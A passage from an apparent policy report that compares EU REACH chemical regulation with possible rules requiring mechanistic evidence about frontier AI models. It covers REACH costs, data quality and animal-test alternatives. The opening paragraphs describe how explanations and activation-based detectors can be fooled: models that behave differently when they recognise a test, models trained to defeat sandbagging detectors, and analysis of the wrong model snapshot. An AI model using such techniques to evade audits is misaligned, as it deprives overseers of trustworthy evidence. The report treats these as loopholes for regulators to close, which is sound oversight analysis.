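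Developers can also make explanations deliberately misleading. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built a classifier that used only race to predict whether a defendant was likely to reoffend, yet could make two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, attribute its decisions to harmless factors. Both methods alter the input many times and measure how the output changes. The classifier detected these artificial inputs and switched to a harmless rule for them, much as a language model might behave well when it recognises a test. The two methods work from outside the model, so the same trick wouldn't necessarily fool researchers who read and change activations. But the sandbagging study by Taylor and colleagues found that developers can also train models to defeat detectors that read activations.

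The second loophole is to analyse a different version of the model, which is the equivalent of testing the wrong material. Anthropic disclosed that its internal analysis of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 used an early snapshot. Another developer might not mention it, or might analyse the finished model and then compress it to make it cheaper to run. ECHA often can't tell whether two batches of a petroleum product are the same, but AI regulators can calculate a digital fingerprint of the analysed weights and compare it with that of the model on sale. The fingerprint changes if even one weight does, so it would reveal any substitution. To show whether the difference mattered, the developer would have to repeat at least the main experiments on the released version.

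A developer might also study a small model, because this is cheaper, and claim that the results hold for a large one. This is read-across, and its three legal conditions apply fairly well. The two models should have similar designs and training, they should be likely to share the same mechanism, and the developer should be able to explain why the similarity implies a shared mechanism. This last condition is hard to meet because models can change in important ways as they grow. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that on most of the tasks studied, the written reasoning of larger and more capable models was a less faithful account of how they reached their answers. A regulator who accepted the small model's results would be relying on a similarity that might disappear at the size that made the large model worth regulating. The regulator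 could instead require the developer to repeat one or two decisive interventions on the large model. Celanese never ran the equivalent test for butyl glycollate, measuring how much of the intact solvent reached the blood of a living animal.

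## What REACH cost and who paid

Companies spent between €2.3 billion and €2.6 billion on meeting the first two REACH deadlines, according to the European Commission's 2018 review. That was between a third and a half more than the Commission's estimate of about €1.7 billion. Nearly all of the money went on registration and on telling customers how to handle substances safely.

| Deadline | Tonnes a year per company | Forecast | Estimated cost |
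|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,000 or more | €1.15 billion | €2.1 billion |
| 2013 | 100 to 1,000 | €0.58 billion | €0.46 billion |

The whole excess over the forecast came from the 2010 deadline, and its size is uncertain. The €2.1 billion estimate comes from an industry survey whose range of €1.1 billion to €4.1 billion barely includes the forecast.

Part of the excess was money that companies paid one another. A company that lacks a required study can buy a letter of access, which lets it rely on a study another company owns. The Commission's original proposal did not require companies to share data, so its forecast included nothing for these letters or for the meetings and lawyers needed to agree on them. The payments for letters cancel out across the industry, since one company's cost is another's income, and the lower total of €2.3 billion leaves them out.

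The Commission had also expected computer predictions to replace many tests. Gubbels, Pelkmans and Schrefler (2013), in *REACH*, a brief from the Brussels think tank CEPS, put the expected saving at €1.3 billion and found that almost none of it had appeared. Companies made up for some of the shortfall by using more read-across than expected.

The European Commission's staff were inconsistent about which cause mattered more. In one passage they attributed the 2010 difference to payments for data, but in their summary of costs they mainly blamed the limited use of computer predictions. Payments for data can't be the whole explanation, because the total without them is still about €600 million above the forecast.

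### Where the money went in 2013

The 2013 figure comes from the European Commission's *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015), a study by the consultancies CSES and RPA and the German institute Ökopol. They completed 1,076 of a planned 1,200 telephone interviews with companies in 15 countries, and 8% of the firms they contacted took part. They also collected 566 online replies, interviewed 56 companies in depth and spoke to 104 authorities, trade associations and other interested parties.

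Only 86 companies gave enough detail for the cost estimate. On average they had spent €66,288 per substance, not counting ECHA's fees. The consultants multiplied this by the average number of companies registering each substance and by the number of substances:

€66,288 × 2.31 × 2,998 ≈ €459 million.

Individual companies' costs per substance ranged from about €5,000 to more than €550,000. The consultants warned that the total could be far from the true figure. The fees would add about €73 million at the survey's averages, although the Commission's 2018 review treats them as already included in the total.

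The total was fairly close to the forecast, but only because two large errors offset each other:

| Average cost per substance | Forecast | 2013 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and coordinating the registration | €38,487 | €82,915 |
| Safety data sheets | €19,844 | €36,358 |
| Tests and access to data | €135,036 | €33,922 |
| Total | €193,367 | €153,195 |

The Commission had expected tests and data to make up 70% of the spending, but they made up 22%. Either companies already had more data than the Commission thought, or they had left out tests that the law required. The consultants had evidence only for the second explanation, from the German screening that found unmet requirements in 58% of the dossiers for the largest-volume substances. The law also lets companies register with a proposal for a long study and pay for it later.

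Some of the apparent saving was therefore a postponed cost. Between 2009 and 2016, ECHA made 1,907 requests for the most important kinds of missing data. The European Commission estimated that meeting them would cost about €200 million, or roughly €105,000 per request. It said this should count as part of the cost of registration, but the total of €2.3 billion to €2.6 billion does not include it.

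### What else the total leaves out

The Commission published its review in March 2018, almost three months before the last deadline, which covered substances made or imported in quantities of 1 to 100 tonnes a year. The 2015 study had predicted that registering those below 10 tonnes would cost €228 million, somewhat less than the original forecast. For those between 10 and 100 tonnes, it predicted a cost of up to €1.14 billion, almost twice the original forecast, in the worst case where the authorities did not accept computer predictions and read-across in time.

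Companies also pay after they register. By 2015 an application for authorisation cost about €120,000 per company for each use, around half of what it had cost two years earlier. That doesn't include the cost of switching to another substance. The restrictions adopted in the review period cost about €170 million a year.

Much of the work companies do to comply with REACH never appears in their accounts as a cost of REACH. Accountants may record it under meetings or product development. The owner of a small British family firm made 17 trips to Brussels in two and a half years to deal with authorisation. A global business appointed someone in each of its main national subsidiaries to manage the replacement of hazardous substances across more than 40,000 products. The consultants recommended a study of the full cost of complying, which their own study had not attempted.

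Public spending on REACH is only partly known. Between 2007 and 2016, ECHA collected €581 million in fees and received €225 million from the EU budget. National authorities enforce the law, but only Ireland could tell the Commission its annual enforcement budget.

The companies that made or imported the chemicals bore most of the cost of registration. Among companies that kept their substances on the market, 69% of those surveyed by telephone and 78% of those surveyed online absorbed the cost, while about a fifth raised prices.

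### The €100 billion benefit

The Commission weighed these costs against potential benefits of about €100 billion over 25 to 30 years and concluded that the costs seemed justified. The benefits estimate predates the law. In an annex to the review, the Commission traces half of it to an "illustrative scenario" from 2003, developed with the support of the World Bank and the World Health Organization, which estimated health benefits of about €50 billion over 30 years. The other half comes from a 2005 study that estimated environmental benefits of up to €50 billion over 25 years.

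According to the annex, nobody has quantified the overall benefits since. The main part of the review nevertheless gives them as "at least" €50 billion for health plus €50 billion for the environment, omitting the "up to" that originally made the environmental figure an upper limit.

The Commission could still be right that REACH is worth its cost. If registration at all three deadlines cost €4 billion, the benefits would only have to reach 4% of the estimate to cover it. But that isn't evidence that they have reached 4%, and the companies have already paid, while most of the benefits are expected later.

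The benefits are hard to measure because cancers can take decades to appear and other laws also reduce exposure to chemicals. The Commission cites a study that estimated savings of at least €1.59 billion from a decline in skin diseases caused by chemicals at work. The study used data from only Germany and the United Kingdom and covered 2004 to 2013, a period that began three years before REACH took effect.

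The evidence is better for restrictions, where officials can compare the harm from one substance with the cost of replacing it. The Commission expected the restrictions in its review period to bring more than €380 million a year in benefits, over twice their cost. But those benefits come from bans and limits, which the EU could impose before REACH, so they are little help in judging whether 65,000 dossiers were worth paying for.

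*Development of REACH* (Ciatti, Vencovsky and colleagues, 2021), a later review of the evidence commissioned by the German Environment Agency, found very few estimates of the benefits in numbers or money, mainly because monitoring data were lacking. The reviewers could not determine, for instance, how far new information about substances had changed workplace practices and so reduced illness. There was also no EU-wide record of how many workers had been exposed to the most worrying substances over time. The reviewers worked for RPA and Ökopol, two of the three organisations behind the 2015 cost study, so they knew the literature well. Their first recommendation was to make better use of existing data.

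### Why the same bill hurts small firms more

Small and medium-sized firms make up 95% of companies in the EU chemical industry, but they submitted only 13% of registrations at the first deadline and 20% at the second, according to Gubbels and colleagues. Most of them sell small volumes, so their main deadline was 2018.

The Commission reports that small and medium-sized firms paid 5% to 25% more per substance than large ones. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from tonnage bands in which at most a few dozen companies replied. In the band with the most replies, 100 to 1,000 tonnes, the smaller firms paid 28% less on average, and the median was €50,000 for both groups.

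Even when firms pay the same price, those that sell less pay more per tonne. Spread over ten years of sales, €50,000 adds €50 to the cost of each tonne for a firm that sells 100 tonnes a year, but less than €6 for one that sells 900.

Firms particularly resented letters of access. One very small importer told the consultants that it had about 80 important substances and a turnover below €3 million, and could not afford letters for even a tenth of them. Another firm complained that competitors used REACH to keep newcomers out. The consultants found some of the cost-sharing conditions from 2010 unfair and discriminatory. In 2016 the EU introduced new data-sharing rules to make the terms fairer and more transparent. It had cut registration fees for smaller firms in 2013, but fees made up only 11% of those firms' costs in the 100 to 1,000 tonne band, so the cut could not help much.

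Many smaller firms also have nobody who can prepare a dossier. Gubbels and colleagues found that most of them used consultants, whose fees were typically about 10% of the cost of registration and sometimes up to 25%. A firm that leaves everything to a consultant may also learn little about its obligations, which continue after registration. Twelve of the interviews behind the brief were with small and medium-sized firms, which Gubbels and colleagues acknowledge is too few to represent the whole group.

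### Substances that disappeared

It makes sense to stop selling a substance that earns less than it costs to register. In the online part of the European Commission's 2015 study, 31% of companies said substances they had used or sold had been withdrawn because of the 2013 deadline. The share was 36% among small and medium-sized firms and 25% among large ones.

These answers don't show how many substances Europe lost, because other companies may still sell a substance that one company withdrew, and companies often drop old products anyway. ECHA had expected registrations for 3,103 substances by the 2013 deadline. Companies did not register 933 of them but registered 828 that ECHA had not expected. The total was therefore close to what ECHA expected, but the additional registrations did not help customers who depended on one of the 933.

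REACH was meant to cause some of these withdrawals. In the telephone survey, 8% of companies said they had chosen not to register a substance because of its hazards, compared with 14% that had dropped products because they were no longer profitable.

The consultants asked 83 companies for more detail about withdrawals and received 31 replies. They included:

- a very small importer that lost about five substances and 20% of its turnover
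- a small manufacturer that kept two products below 100 tonnes a year to postpone registration until 2018, giving up an estimated 2% to 3% of its turnover
- a large manufacturer that had 78 substances to register in 2018 and planned to drop 32, some of which sister companies outside the EU would make instead
- another large manufacturer that split its production or imports between two legal entities to save on registration.

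The consultants cautioned that small firms in serious trouble may have been the most likely to reply.

### Paying twice for the same data in Britain

Britain has had to decide whether companies should pay again for evidence that already exists. It left the EU's system at the start of 2021 and set up its own, UK REACH, which covers England, Scotland and Wales. Companies could carry over their EU registrations but would later have to give the British regulator the data behind them. Many had bought the right to use another company's studies only in the EU, so they would have to buy a further right for Britain or repeat the tests.

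The environment department, Defra, estimated that this would cost industry around £2 billion, with a range of £1.3 billion to £3.5 billion. Most of that would pay for information that ECHA already had. In 2024 Defra consulted on a lighter model, under which companies would submit less data on hazards and more on how people in Britain use each substance and come into contact with it.

The UK government has kept moving the deadlines for companies to submit their full data. *EU REACH regulation* (Ranger, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the government confirmed plans to move them from October 2026, 2028 and 2030 to October 2029, 2030 and 2031. The first companies would then have to submit their data almost nine years after UK REACH began.

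Postponement saves companies money but leaves the regulator with very little data. According to *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*, an annual report from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), most dossiers still contained little data at the end of 2025. HSE therefore concentrated on new substances that had never been registered in the EU. Since 2021, it had checked 51 of the 116 dossiers for these substances and asked for more data on 11.

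That is a much lower failure rate than ECHA's 69%, but the two sets of dossiers differ. Forty of the British agency's 51 were for less than 10 tonnes a year, the band where the law requires the least data. In that band, the British agency wanted more data in 20% of cases, compared with 31% for ECHA.

### The price of looking inside a model

A chemical company can get a quote from a laboratory for standard toxicity tests before it decides whether to register, but an AI developer can't get one for mechanistic evidence because no law has specified the analysis. There is no established figure for what a full analysis of a frontier model would cost. The few figures that exist cover parts of the work, mostly for older methods.

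Staff time was the main limit on tracing circuits in 2025. Anthropic said that year that its researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind one prompt of a few dozen words. At three hours each, 10,000 prompts would take one person about 17 years of full-time work. AI agents can now do some of this work, which should make it much cheaper, but somebody still has to check their conclusions.

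The best-documented case for computing power is Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained in 2024 on its small Gemma 2 models. It took about 15% as much computation as training the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. That share may not hold for a much larger model, and the computation needed depends heavily on how thorough the search for features is. Anthropic said in the same year that finding every feature in one of its models with the methods of the time would take far more computation than training the model had. Training a simple probe takes very little computation by comparison.

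The cost of delay could easily be the largest of the three, but it is the least known because there is no public example of a developer holding back a frontier model to wait for interpretability results. To use invented numbers, an analysis that needs 20 researchers for three months, at $1 million each a year, plus $30 million of computing would cost $35 million. If the new model would earn an extra $100 million a week, a four-week delay would cost $400 million. A developer could avoid most of the delay cost by doing the work during training, as long as the law let it repeat only the decisive experiments on the finished model.

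All of these cost estimates are for a rule that requires a defined analysis. Nobody can estimate the cost of proving that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, because nobody knows how to prove this. Even a defined analysis would probably cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, which is one basis for the objection that a mandate would favour the biggest companies.

A government could get a first measurement of what mechanistic evidence costs fairly cheaply. Anthropic already analyses the internals of its major models for its system cards, so a regulator could ask it to record the staff hours and computing power this takes for the next model, and any days it adds to the schedule.

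## Whether REACH produced better science or more paperwork

Between 2005 and 2016, companies in the EU concluded that about 2,000 more of their substances might cause cancer. By March 2016 they had submitted only 15 new cancer studies under REACH. Both figures appear in annexes to the European Commission's 2018 review. REACH made companies collect and reread a great deal of existing evidence, but it led to far fewer new experiments than its designers expected.

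### Hazard warnings and new tests

A company that sells a chemical in the EU must classify its hazards and put the matching warnings on the label. The EU sets binding classifications for some substances, and companies classify the rest themselves from the evidence they have. Consultants working for the European Commission compared the self-classifications of 7,709 substances that appeared on lists from both January 2005 and February 2016.

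| Hazard | Substances added | Increase | Implied number in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to genes | 1,731 | 3,329% | 50 |
| Allergy through breathing | 1,118 | 538% | 210 |
| Cancer | 2,043 | 284% | 720 |
| Harm to reproduction | 384 | 229% | 170 |
| Skin allergy | 1,192 | 132% | 900 |
| Harm to life in water | 1,547 | 40% | 3,900 |
| Poisoning from a single dose | 1,077 | 32% | 3,400 |

The last column divides the number added by the percentage increase, which gives the approximate number classified in 2005. The percentage increase for damage to genes is so large because companies had classified only about 50 of these substances for that hazard.

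Not all of the increase can be attributed to REACH. The EU replaced its classification system between the two dates, so the consultants had to translate old warning phrases into new ones, and a poor match could look like a newly discovered hazard. The new system also required companies to report hazardous substances that they did not have to register under REACH.

REACH's staggered deadlines briefly created a comparison group that would help to separate these causes. In 2012 companies had registered most of their substances above 1,000 tonnes a year, but had yet to register many of those between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, which were due in 2013. If warnings had by then increased much faster for the larger-volume substances, registration would be the likely reason. Figures for 2005 and 2016 alone can't show whether that happened.

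New tests explain little of the increase. In 2003 the Commission's researchers estimated how many tests REACH would require, and the European Commission later compared that estimate with what companies had submitted:

| Type of study | Expected in 2003 | Submitted by March 2016 | Further tests proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to genes, in bacteria or cells | 2,916 | 3,187 | Not applicable |
| Damage to genes, in animals | 6,580 | 297 | Not applicable |
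| Effects of repeated doses | 4,751 | 775 | 359 |
| Harm to unborn offspring | 2,893 | 369 | 467 |
| Fertility | 2,135 | 73 | 183 |
| Cancer | 121 | 15 | 0 |

Only the cheap test in bacteria or cells exceeded the forecast. The shortfall in other tests spared many animals, which was one of the law's aims, but the Commission acknowledged that companies had also produced less information about hazards than it had predicted. Companies had mostly filled the gaps with adaptations.

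A scientific dispute among member states over whether to switch to a newer study held up some of the fertility studies. The newer study can also look for damage to the developing brain and immune system, and it usually needs fewer animals. Between 2011 and 2014, ECHA passed 216 draft decisions on reproductive toxicity to the Commission because of this dispute. The Commission put them on hold until it changed the requirement in 2015. Companies now have to use a better study, but the public waited years longer for the results.

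If companies did so few tests, they must have found most of the hazards in some other way. For more than 700 substances, registration led to stricter classifications for cancer, damage to genes or harm to reproduction. The European Commission thinks this was mainly because companies better understood hazardous components and impurities. For instance, a petroleum solvent that contains more than 0.1% benzene generally needs a cancer warning because benzene causes leukaemia. A company might discover that much benzene only when it has to write down exactly what is in the solvent. This paperwork could protect a worker as much as a new experiment would.

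### The baseline study

The most systematic attempt to measure progress is the *REACH baseline study 10 years update*, prepared for Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. It gives each substance a Risk Score, which combines its toxicity with people's likely exposure to it, and a Quality Score for the data behind that estimate. The study uses 237 reference substances, and the update examines 94 of them in detail. Between the 2007 baseline and September 2015, the data improved and the estimated risks fell for workers, consumers, the environment and people exposed through the environment.

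The evidence that data quality improved is fairly convincing, because the researchers applied one method to a fixed list of substances. The improvement also fits the timing of the deadlines. An update after five years found better data for substances that companies had registered by August 2011, and the ten-year update found a similar improvement for those registered by the 2013 deadline. However, the five-year update did not reassess the substances that companies had yet to register, which would have made a useful comparison group.

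The lower Risk Scores are weaker evidence because the researchers calculated them largely from companies' dossiers, and nobody measured the air in a sample of factories. Risk assessors also tend to assume the worst when data are missing, so a company that fills a gap can lower the estimated risk of a substance even if workers breathe in as much of it as before.

Indicators from ECHA and the EEA, the EU's environment agency, show that total use of the most harmful chemicals is still growing, though more slowly than the chemicals market. REACH may be partly responsible for the slower growth, but the indicators can't show how fast use would have grown without it.

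### A database for other researchers

ECHA publishes the study results from registration dossiers so that other scientists can use them. According to ECHA (2023), the collection covers about 23,000 substances and contains millions of data points. The agency also feeds the data into the QSAR Toolbox, free software for predicting a chemical's properties from its structure and from data on similar chemicals.

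Thomas Luechtefeld, Thomas Hartung and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University extracted data on about 10,000 substances from the dossiers. Laboratories had often tested the same substance several times, so the researchers could check how often a repeated animal test gave the same answer. In a paper published in 2018, they reported that it did so between 78% and 96% of the time, depending on the test. They also trained a computer model on a larger dataset to predict nine kinds of hazard. The average of its success rates on hazardous and harmless substances was between 80% and 95%.

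Other specialists in computer predictions strongly criticised the work. One general difficulty is that dossiers contain predictions as well as measurements. If a company assumed that its chemical was harmless because a similar one was, a model that also relies on similarity will probably make the same prediction, and both may be wrong. The figures on repeated tests are less affected by this problem and are useful in themselves, because regulators often treat an animal study as the correct answer when they judge a new method.

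Much of the database consists of old studies. In March 2016 it contained about two and a half times as many experiments from before 2009 as from later years. CIRS reports that by July 2025 about half were still from before REACH. But putting old results in one public place and a common format is a scientific gain, and it is easier to attribute to REACH than most of the other improvements because companies previously had no general duty to publish the results.

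### What authorities did with the evidence

Better data are of limited use if nobody acts on them. One measure of action is how often the EU sets a binding classification for a substance, which every company selling it must use. The European Commission counted 450 between June 2008 and April 2016, or about 56 a year. In the 41 years before that, the EU classified 7,900 substances, about 190 a year.

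The 450 is the sum of the figures for each kind of hazard, so a substance that is both toxic and corrosive appears twice. The older total counts substances, so using that measure for both periods would make the slowdown look even worse.

However, the law had also changed. Since 2008 it has concentrated on pesticides, biocides and the most serious hazards, such as cancer, and a scientific committee now examines each proposal. One careful decision about a carcinogen may be worth more than several about skin irritants. The committee's output grew from about 30 opinions in 2012 to around 50 a year by the time of the review, which suggests that better data were starting to reach the authorities. But the Commission also mentions the member states' limited resources, which more data from companies can't fix.

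The *Chemical Evaluation report* by the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, found that member states had completed 94 evaluations of particular substances by the end of 2018 and confirmed a concern in 46 of them. Authorities had begun to control the risk in 12 of those 46 cases: ten proposals for a binding classification, one restriction and one listing as a substance of very high concern. They had taken no further action in the other 34.

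A snapshot like this makes follow-up look rarer than it will eventually be, because an evaluation that finished in late 2018 could hardly have led to a restriction by December. Tracking every substance for a fixed period, such as five years after its evaluation, would be fairer. The count also leaves out voluntary action, and ECHA knows of companies that responded to new information by strengthening their warnings or withdrawing a substance. Even so, 34 out of 46 is a lot. Of the 196 evaluations still open, 126 needed more data from companies, and the EEB expected these to take seven to nine years in total.

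Companies sometimes stop using a substance before authorities force them to. Twenty-five companies had registered DEHP, a chemical that softens plastic, but only three manufacturers applied for permission to continue once the EU put it on the authorisation list. EU production of DEHP and two related chemicals fell by more than half between 2010 and 2015. REACH probably caused part of this decline, but customers were also turning against these chemicals, and other laws already limited their use in products such as toys.

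A replacement can be harmful too. In an industry survey that the European Commission cites, 35% of companies had replaced at least one substance with an alternative that later proved to be a concern. They often chose a close chemical relative, which does the same job but may also have the same effects on the body.

### Safety advice for people who use the chemicals

REACH also requires suppliers to pass on safety information. For many hazardous substances, they must attach exposure scenarios to the safety data sheet. These scenarios describe how to use the substance safely, including details such as ventilation, gloves and the maximum length of a shift. A paint company can't write sensible instructions for its customers if its own suppliers send it poor ones.

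Two Dutch studies cited by the European Commission found that between a quarter and a half of the companies surveyed had no safety data sheets or only outdated ones. Three-quarters of the sheets examined were of poor quality, and fewer than a fifth of those had exposure scenarios attached. When inspectors in one member state visited companies that treat metal surfaces, 87% had the basic sheets but only 37% had the extended version.

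Some of those companies may not have needed the extended version, since they mostly used mixtures and suppliers do not have to write one for a mixture. Safety data sheets also existed before REACH, and without an earlier survey of the same companies, nobody can say whether the sheets became better or worse. Still, the Dutch results show that information in a dossier often failed to reach the people handling the chemical.

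About half of companies changed their safety measures after receiving an extended sheet. Most changes were small, such as new protective equipment (20% of companies) or revised instructions (12%). EU law on safety at work treats protective equipment as a last resort, after removing the hazard or controlling it by technical means. Perhaps the sheets did not give companies enough information to do more. In a public consultation on REACH, almost 70% of respondents considered the data adequate for classifying a substance, but less than 20% considered them sufficient for setting limits on exposure at work.

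### Research and new products

The European Commission hoped that REACH would encourage companies to invent safer chemicals. An annex to its 2018 review refers to the Porter hypothesis, the idea that strict environmental rules can push companies into research that eventually makes them more competitive. But 35% of the companies surveyed for the Commission's 2015 study said REACH had reduced their capacity to innovate, while 11% said it had increased it.

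In the European Commission's 2015 study, 26% of companies interviewed by telephone said that REACH had led to more research and development, but only 8% of those surveyed online did. The consultants could not explain the difference but thought the online respondents knew more about REACH.

About a fifth of companies said they had launched a product or service because of what they had learned from complying. The consultants then asked 83 of the respondents for details. Of the 28 that replied, six could name an opportunity they had taken, such as new flame retardants to replace a hazardous one. Companies may keep successful products secret, but many seem to have given REACH too much credit in the first survey.

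The same study asked which parts of REACH had stimulated new products:

| Source of information | Companies that found it a stimulus |
|---|---|
| Candidate list of substances of very high concern | 19.6% |
| Writing safety data sheets | 19.1% |
| Information from suppliers and customers | 17.1% |
| Preparing a registration dossier | 4.8% |

Companies seem to have learned more from the candidate list, a warning that the EU might later restrict a substance, than from compiling their own data. The numbers don't measure scientific value, since a dossier can be excellent without suggesting a new product. But they give little support to the hope that companies would discover new products while compiling dossiers.

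Even where REACH prompted research, companies and officials disagreed about whether to call it innovation. The official definition includes any significantly improved product or process. But a company that spends two years replacing an ingredient in a paint that then sells no better tends to call the work compliance. The work is still worthwhile for the public if the new paint is safer.

REACH most clearly hindered research by taking up staff time. In the online survey, about an eighth of companies had permanently moved research staff to REACH work, and another fifth had done so temporarily. The study's summary puts the total at nearly half, perhaps because it counts everyone who did not answer "no". Of the 75 companies asked what share of their researchers they had moved, 36% said less than a tenth and 23% said between a quarter and a half. In a very small firm, the only chemist may be responsible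 for both research and compliance.

REACH also delayed some products. Slightly more than half of the companies that answered a question about time to market reported no change. About 18% reported a delay of less than six months and 17% a longer one, while only 1% said they brought products to market faster.

All of these answers depend on companies' guesses about what they would have done without REACH. A company that resents the law may blame it for a project that would have failed anyway, and most of the firms the consultants approached did not take part. Research spending by similar companies outside the EU would make a better comparison, but large chemical companies sell in Europe wherever they are based, so REACH affects them too.

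### New substances and the research exemption

Companies have steadily used the five-year exemption from registration for research and development. According to the European Commission, they notified between 5 and 20 new substances a month under it from 2008 to 2016, with no clear trend. The exemption makes experiments cheaper, but steady use doesn't show whether it led to additional experiments. Large firms submitted 82% of all notifications up to 2014, and nearly a third of the smaller companies on a Commission panel had never heard of the exemption.

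Companies had registered 1,745 new substances by March 2017, or about 195 a year. ECHA saw no sign that REACH had made the earlier trend worse, but it warned that the figures were hard to compare. REACH requires registration from one tonne a year, while the earlier threshold was 10 kilograms, so many substances that would once have appeared in the statistics no longer do. REACH made innovation easier for those substances.

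More recent figures are worse. CIRS reports that registrations of new substances with hazard data fell from 889 in 2019–2022 to 424 in 2022–2025. ECHA's count also includes some older substances that have become subject to full data requirements, so the fall may not be entirely in new inventions. European producers also faced very high energy prices in the later period. The figures are a reason to re-examine the reassuring conclusion of 2018, but we can't conclude from them that REACH caused the decline.

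### Adverse outcome pathways

Most of the long studies that REACH requires show whether a substance harms animals but give little evidence of how. Since 2012 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that agrees international test methods, has run a programme to describe the mechanisms toxicologists study in a standard form, called an adverse outcome pathway. This is a chain of events that starts when a chemical interacts with a molecule in the body and ends in illness or some other harm. Each link needs evidence that one event causes the next.

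A pathway describes the chain of events that leads to a kind of harm, whichever chemical starts it. To find out whether a new chemical could cause that harm, a laboratory tests whether it triggers the early events, often in cells or in a test tube. This works well if the pathway is complete and no other route leads to the same harm. If another route exists, the chemical could pass every test and still cause the harm.

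### How the cancer agency uses mechanisms

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, has explicit rules for this kind of evidence. Its expert groups consider studies of people, experiments on animals and research into mechanisms, then place a substance in Group 1 (causes cancer in humans), 2A (probably does), 2B (possibly does) or 3 (the evidence does not allow a classification). IARC is not a regulator, but California, for example, relies on its findings for the Proposition 65 list.

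Mechanistic evidence can raise a classification. In 1994 IARC put ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise equipment, in Group 1, although studies of exposed workers gave only limited evidence that it caused cancer. The gas caused cancer in animals, it reacts directly with DNA, and exposed workers had damaged chromosomes. The experts concluded that the gas acted the same way in people as in animals. Without the mechanistic evidence, they would have had to wait for stronger evidence of cancer in workers.

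Mechanistic evidence can also lower a classification if there is strong evidence that the mechanism in animals does not operate in humans. Saccharin causes bladder tumours in rats because large doses form crystals in their urine that irritate the bladder. Human urine has a different composition, so in 1999 IARC moved saccharin from Group 2B to Group 3.

IARC used similar reasoning when it moved DEHP, the plastic softener, from Group 2B to Group 3 in 2000. DEHP causes liver tumours in rats and mice, apparently by activating a receptor that has much weaker effects in human livers. Later experiments found liver tumours even in mice that lacked the receptor, so the chemical had to be acting through another mechanism too. In 2011 IARC moved it back to Group 2B.

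Experts need to show that one harmful mechanism operates in people to raise a classification, but they can lower it only if they are confident that they haven't missed another mechanism that does. IARC therefore has good reason to ask for strong evidence before it declares an animal result irrelevant.

### Skin allergy, from hypothesis to legal requirement

Skin sensitisation, the process by which a chemical makes someone allergic to it, was the first case in which mechanism-based tests replaced an animal test as the standard requirement under REACH. The basic idea goes back at least to 1935, when Karl Landsteiner and John Jacobs reported that the chemicals that made guinea pigs allergic were generally those that reacted with proteins.

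Scientists later worked out the other steps. The chemical binds to proteins in the skin, and skin cells respond with alarm signals. Immune cells then carry the altered protein to a lymph node, where the T cells that recognise it multiply. The next time the person touches the chemical, those T cells cause a rash.

Companies developed a test for each of the first three steps. One mixes the chemical with short pieces of protein and measures how much of the protein the chemical uses up. Another uses modified skin cells that glow when an alarm gene switches on. The last checks cells that resemble the skin's immune cells for signs of activation on their surface.

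| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1935 | Landsteiner and Jacobs connect skin allergy with reactions to proteins |
| 2004 | Scientists at Procter & Gamble publish the protein test |
| 2012 | The OECD publishes the adverse outcome pathway |
| 2015 | The OECD adopts guidelines for the protein and skin cell tests |
| 2016 | The OECD adopts the immune cell test, and REACH makes tests of this kind the standard requirement |
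| 2021 | The OECD adopts a guideline for combining the results |

The official test guideline came about 80 years after the hypothesis, but only 11 years after the protein test was published. The law changed less than two years later. Guinea pig and mouse tests had been available for decades, so companies had little need for another test until 2003, when the EU decided to phase out the sale of cosmetics tested on animals. The last part of that ban took effect in 2013. The ban gave cosmetics companies a strong reason to find another test, probably stronger than the one REACH gave chemical companies, which could still use animals if they had no accepted alternative.

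The OECD adopted its first guidelines for these tests two years after the ban's final deadline. Until then, cosmetics companies had to make do with existing data and with methods that no regulator had formally accepted.

Validation accounted for some of the delay. Several laboratories have to test the same chemicals without knowing which ones cause allergies, and show that their results are consistent and mostly correct. Independent scientists then review the study before OECD countries agree on a guideline. The EU also has to add the method to its own list, which takes longer partly because it translates each long technical protocol into all its official languages. According to ECHA (2023), adopting reliable replacements for animal tests of skin allergy and of skin and eye irritation took nearly a decade.

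Making the tests compulsory did not settle how to use them. The 2016 requirement still allowed an animal test when the new methods did not suit a substance or could not provide enough information. It also came five years before there was an agreed way to decide what to do when the results disagreed. One approach in the 2021 guideline is to accept the answer that two of the three tests give. If each test is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

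3*a*² − 2*a*³.

At *a* = 80%, roughly the accuracy of each test alone, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The real improvement is probably smaller because the tests share some weaknesses. For example, all three can miss a chemical that becomes reactive only after the body alters it. Judged against data from human volunteers and patients, the combination still did at least as well as the mouse test it was meant to replace.

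The guideline could affect many products. Citeline's *ECHA*, a trade news report on the guideline's adoption, reported that more than 14,000 substances on the EU market showed some sign of causing skin allergies. The method is still developing, and the OECD's *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2026) accompanies a third edition of the guideline.

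Companies switched to skin allergy tests without animals once those tests had official status. Up to March 2016, they had submitted 1,517 new animal studies of skin allergy and 102 studies without animals. According to CIRS, nearly all the new studies between 2022 and 2025 used the new methods. The guidelines and the legal requirement arrived so close together that it is difficult to tell which mattered more. Skin irritation is a rough comparison, because tests without animals were accepted there earlier. They made up about two-thirds of new studies by March 2016, just before the EU dropped its standard requirement for an animal test, and 89% in 2022–2025. Official methods therefore seem to have caused much of the shift, and the change in the law seems to have sped up the rest.

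### Who paid for validation

Companies and taxpayers shared the cost of the skin allergy tests. Procter & Gamble developed the protein test, the Swiss fragrance maker Givaudan developed the skin cell test, and the Japanese companies Kao and Shiseido developed the immune cell test. Givaudan also organised the validation of its test. The EU's reference laboratory for alternatives to animal testing coordinated the validation of the other two and arranged the scientific review of all three.

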